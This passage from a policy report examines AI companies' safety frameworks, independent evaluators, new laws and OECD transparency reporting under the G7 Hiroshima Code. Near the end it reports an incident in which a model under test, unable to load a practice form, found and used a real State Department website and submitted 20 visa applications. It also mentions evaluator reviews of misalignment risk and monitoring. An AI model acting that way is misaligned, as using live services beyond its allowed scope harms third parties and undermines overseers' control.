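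The findings on weakened commitments matter more for a comparison with the Code, since companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give such teams fuller versions of its publications. Its February draft also contained specific capability thresholds. The final version dropped them a month after xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds.

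Google DeepMind's framework had defined one threshold for AI research as a substantial acceleration, for example a doubling, from 2020–2024 rates. Version 3.0 changed that baseline to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and allowed the company to justify a release by how little risk it added compared with competitors' models. Version 3.1 added a section on governance, but the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

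Anthropic made the largest change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause regardless of what other developers did. It argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It now promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining the change at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done with theirs. The argument has some force, but the company's firmest stopping rule now depends on facts about its rivals, and Anthropic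 says it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met.

### Outside evaluators

Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had committed to letting outside evaluators write and publish their findings without interference. Anthropic's newer policy partly addresses this. Reviewers of its risk reports may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. They may publish criticism if they leave out confidential information, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, must approve their selection. The G7 asked for "independent external testing" without specifying any of these conditions. But Anthropic has to commission such a review only if the trust requests one, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research.

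In practice, evaluators gained more access than that minimum in late 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Five days later, METR published its review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough, but it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples missing from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

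OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. They work in a secure environment on the company's premises, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Each has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication delays. Both arrangements are more demanding than the Code, but they are new, and the companies chose the evaluators themselves.

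### Where frameworks become law

Unlike the Code, parts of these frameworks now have legal force. Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can show that they comply by signing the EU's own Code of Practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which covers released models and, in some cases, models used only internally. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach. Anthropic likewise uses separate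 documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy.

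## What have companies reported under the Code, and can the reports be checked?

Companies have mostly described their procedures for handling risk, and readers can check little of what they wrote. By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, and some organisations had reported twice. The reporting organisations include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and a Korean preparatory school.

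### The first questionnaire

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, a February 2025 questionnaire, has 39 questions in seven sections. Most of the questions on Actions 1 and 2 are in the first two sections. The OECD first asks how a company defines or classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks". The G7 did not define "unreasonable risks", so each company supplies its own definition. The OECD then asks what practices the company uses to "identify and evaluate risks". Other questions cover red-teaming, outside experts, and rewards for people who report weaknesses.

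The second section includes the question "When does testing take place in secure environments, if at all, and how?" Its last question is how the organization addresses "vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse", including after deployment.

None of the 39 questions mentions CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities or self-replication, although Action 1 lists all three. The OECD does ask directly about harmful bias and privacy, but its cybersecurity questions are about protecting the company's own systems and model weights. A company can therefore answer every question without addressing whether its model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

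The questions also cover only companies' practices, so a company has to say whether it shares information about incidents, but not how many it had or what went wrong.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's first reports

The OECD published both companies' reports on the evening of 15 April 2025. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI named some of the severe risks without being prompted. It listed eight kinds of risk that it monitors, from unfair bias to a model's ability to assist with cyber, chemical or biological attacks. It also said it tests for "model autonomy", the closest its answers on identifying risks come to mentioning self-replication.

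OpenAI reported that before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who came from 29 countries and collectively spoke 45 languages. They had access to versions of the model from different stages of training. The company also named organisations that had tested its models, including the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, METR and Apollo Research. It said it used classifiers, rules, content review, and manual and automated analysis to detect misuse after release.

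This shows which methods OpenAI used and who took part. Naming the outside testers makes the report easier to check, because METR or Apollo could contradict a false account of its own work. But for test results, OpenAI referred readers to its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. It also said it classifies risks as acceptable, in need of mitigation or unacceptable, but did not give the thresholds between them.

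Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains much less. Of the 16 answers in the first two sections, 15 direct readers to the Transparency Hub on the company's website. The other is "yes", to a question about whether Anthropic uses incident reports to help identify risks. In later sections, which are slightly more informative, Anthropic said that all its staff learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy when they join, and that it had signed an agreement to share information on threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

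This is not evidence that Anthropic did less than OpenAI. Most of the answers point to the *Voluntary Commitments* part of Anthropic's website, where the company describes how it updates its usage policy and detection methods as it learns how people use its models. It also lists the G7 Code there under "Related Commitments", a clearer sign of acceptance than its 2023 statement that the Code would inform its practices.

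However, Anthropic can change its website at any time, so someone who follows a link from the April 2025 report may not find what was there then. This makes it difficult to compare one year's report with the next and see what the company changed, which is one of the main purposes of regular reporting.

### Studies of the first reports

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks*, published in September 2025, covers 20 submissions. According to the OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, many organisations reported adversarial testing such as red-teaming, and those with highly capable models had set capability thresholds. Larger technology firms tended to focus on systemic risks and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. The OECD did not verify the submissions, so these findings show only what organisations reported.

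This analysis must have covered 20 reports, the number given in its abstract. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives 25, but five of the 25 reports from 2025 appeared between October and December, after the analysis had come out.

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) examines why companies take part. The researchers interviewed people at seven Japanese and four American companies, which were among the first 19 organisations to report. Most interviewees had drafted their company's report. Anthropic was among the eight organisations the researchers could not interview.

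Some companies wanted to show international bodies or their own governments that they were acting responsibly. Others were writing for the general public or for business customers, who could use the report when choosing a supplier. Many also found the work useful internally, because departments had to coordinate their answers and came to a shared understanding of who was responsible for what. The OECD's summary adds that companies could compare their practices with those of their peers. These benefits are plausible and don't depend on anybody checking the reports, but the accounts of them come from people who had already decided to take part.

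The interviewees also complained that some questions were unclear. They did not know how much detail to give, or whether to describe a particular model or the whole company. One company submitted about 10 pages and another about 60.

In June 2025 the researchers presented evaluation criteria and a sample ranking to a meeting of companies, officials and academics in Tokyo. Some participants objected strongly. Ema and colleagues conclude that simple rankings could discourage companies from reporting, or lead them to focus on their scores rather than openness. They suggest keeping external audits separate from the reporting framework. According to the OECD, participants also thought a ranking could penalise honesty.

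Careless scoring could discourage companies from reporting honestly. A company that admits its filter misses one dangerous request in ten could look worse than one that publishes nothing. A scorer could avoid this by giving credit for publishing the figure. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they scored companies on the White House commitments, where a company with no public evidence scored zero. The companies that object to rankings would themselves be ranked, so their objection should not settle the matter.

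The most critical study of the first round, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), came from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. It drew on a review of 24 submissions, 110 survey responses and interviews with people who had designed or used the framework. It found that most answers "remained high-level and difficult to verify". Organisations often did not distinguish what they already did from what they planned to do. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or other figures that would show whether the programmes worked.

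A third of the submissions relied heavily on links. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with information on specific models, and one concentrated on specific models, which made the submissions hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that developers under intense public scrutiny could have given more detail but sometimes gave less, and referred readers to their own published documents. Anthropic's report is a good example.

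The study partly blames the questionnaire. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer without explaining how it does X. Bogen and colleagues recommend more guidance and some quantitative measures. They also recommend that reports state which parts an independent auditor has checked, who checked them, when, and what they found.

The survey is weaker evidence than the review of submissions, because the researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study appeared. These ties may have influenced the study, though it still criticises large developers.

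### Version 2.0

The OECD dealt with some of these complaints in version 2.0, which it launched on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), the new version directs each organisation to the questions that matter most for its role, whether it develops models, builds applications or deploys systems. It also covers AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks with some independence. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each describes it.

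More than 50 organisations had pledged to report under version 2.0 by the launch, but only about 20 of them were on the OECD's list of reports at the end of November. OpenAI and Microsoft had kept their pledges, while Amazon and Mistral AI had not yet. Anthropic had not pledged but reported anyway. Google probably did too, since the list includes an American report of 2 October 2026 without a company name, and an earlier nameless entry matches Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

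There is no full review of the new reports yet. The OECD had planned to base one on reports submitted by 1 September 2026, but now says it will use those submitted by 15 January 2027. Its staff have published early findings from the 31 reports submitted between June and September.

The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, dated 1 December, finds that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Of these, 20 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the model, the tools an agent can use and the data it can access. This is relevant to Action 1, which mentions tool use and control of physical systems. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous when connected to a power plant's controls, and an assessment of the model alone could miss that.

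*Unmitigated* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the research group MIT FutureTech, accepts that version 2.0 is an improvement. Version 2.0 includes indicative thresholds for systemic risks, answer options that refer to specific risk areas, and a question about situations in which a system could pose intolerable risk. But the study objects that the OECD still doesn't ask organisations which risks they face or which mitigation addresses each one. A developer could report that it uses access controls, red-teaming and monitoring, and readers would not know whether these measures were meant to prevent biological attacks, fraud or something else, or be able to judge whether they were adequate.

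The same study suggests that companies will not link their mitigations to specific risks unprompted. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the largest 100, 71 described some mitigation, but they rarely connected it to a specific risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions). The sample did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which were not listed companies at the time, so these percentages can't be applied to them. The result is still a good reason for the OECD to ask about severe risks by name.

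Saeri and colleagues compare AI reporting with early climate reporting, which was also voluntary and inconsistent. They cite research finding that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the UK required them to disclose emissions in their annual reports. This is encouraging, but emissions are much easier to measure than the chance that a model will help a terrorist.

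Some companies already have to prepare similar information for regulators. The French AI safety centre CeSIA compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice, and the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* presents the results. CeSIA found that 80% of the questions refer to requirements in the EU rules and that 58% of those align strongly or partially, which is a little under half of all the questions (0.80 × 0.58 ≈ 0.46). A company could reuse its EU evidence for these answers, which would save work and might make the answers more reliable, but the public still could not see the evidence.

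### Who checks the reports?

Nobody routinely checks whether the reports are true. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance". A report consisting almost entirely of links would pass these checks. The OECD may ask for supporting information, which it does not publish, and organisations must attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge.

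Organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire appear under the "HAIP Brand" on the OECD's website. This is the closest thing the Code has to a list of signatories, although the OECD says it neither endorses the organisations nor certifies that they comply. It may remove an organisation that gave false information or acted inconsistently with its report. But the OECD does not look for false answers, so this mild sanction would depend on an employee, journalist or researcher finding them.

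The OECD may also remove organisations that have not reported for over a year. Amazon's only listed report dates from 31 October 2025, so it had passed that limit by the end of November 2026.

Incidents can reveal problems that a company's description of its procedures would not. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found and used the real one. The department processed none of the applications. The White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, which a yearly questionnaire about procedures doesn't allow, and put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process.

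Outside auditors could check more of what companies say about themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire such auditors under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that they have until 31 December to do so.

Readers of OpenAI's OECD report have to trust its description of how the company detects misuse, but an auditor with enough access could check that description against the company's records. How much the public gains will depend on what auditors are allowed to see and publish. The companies also choose their own auditors, and the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors may have to start work before they know which standards to apply.
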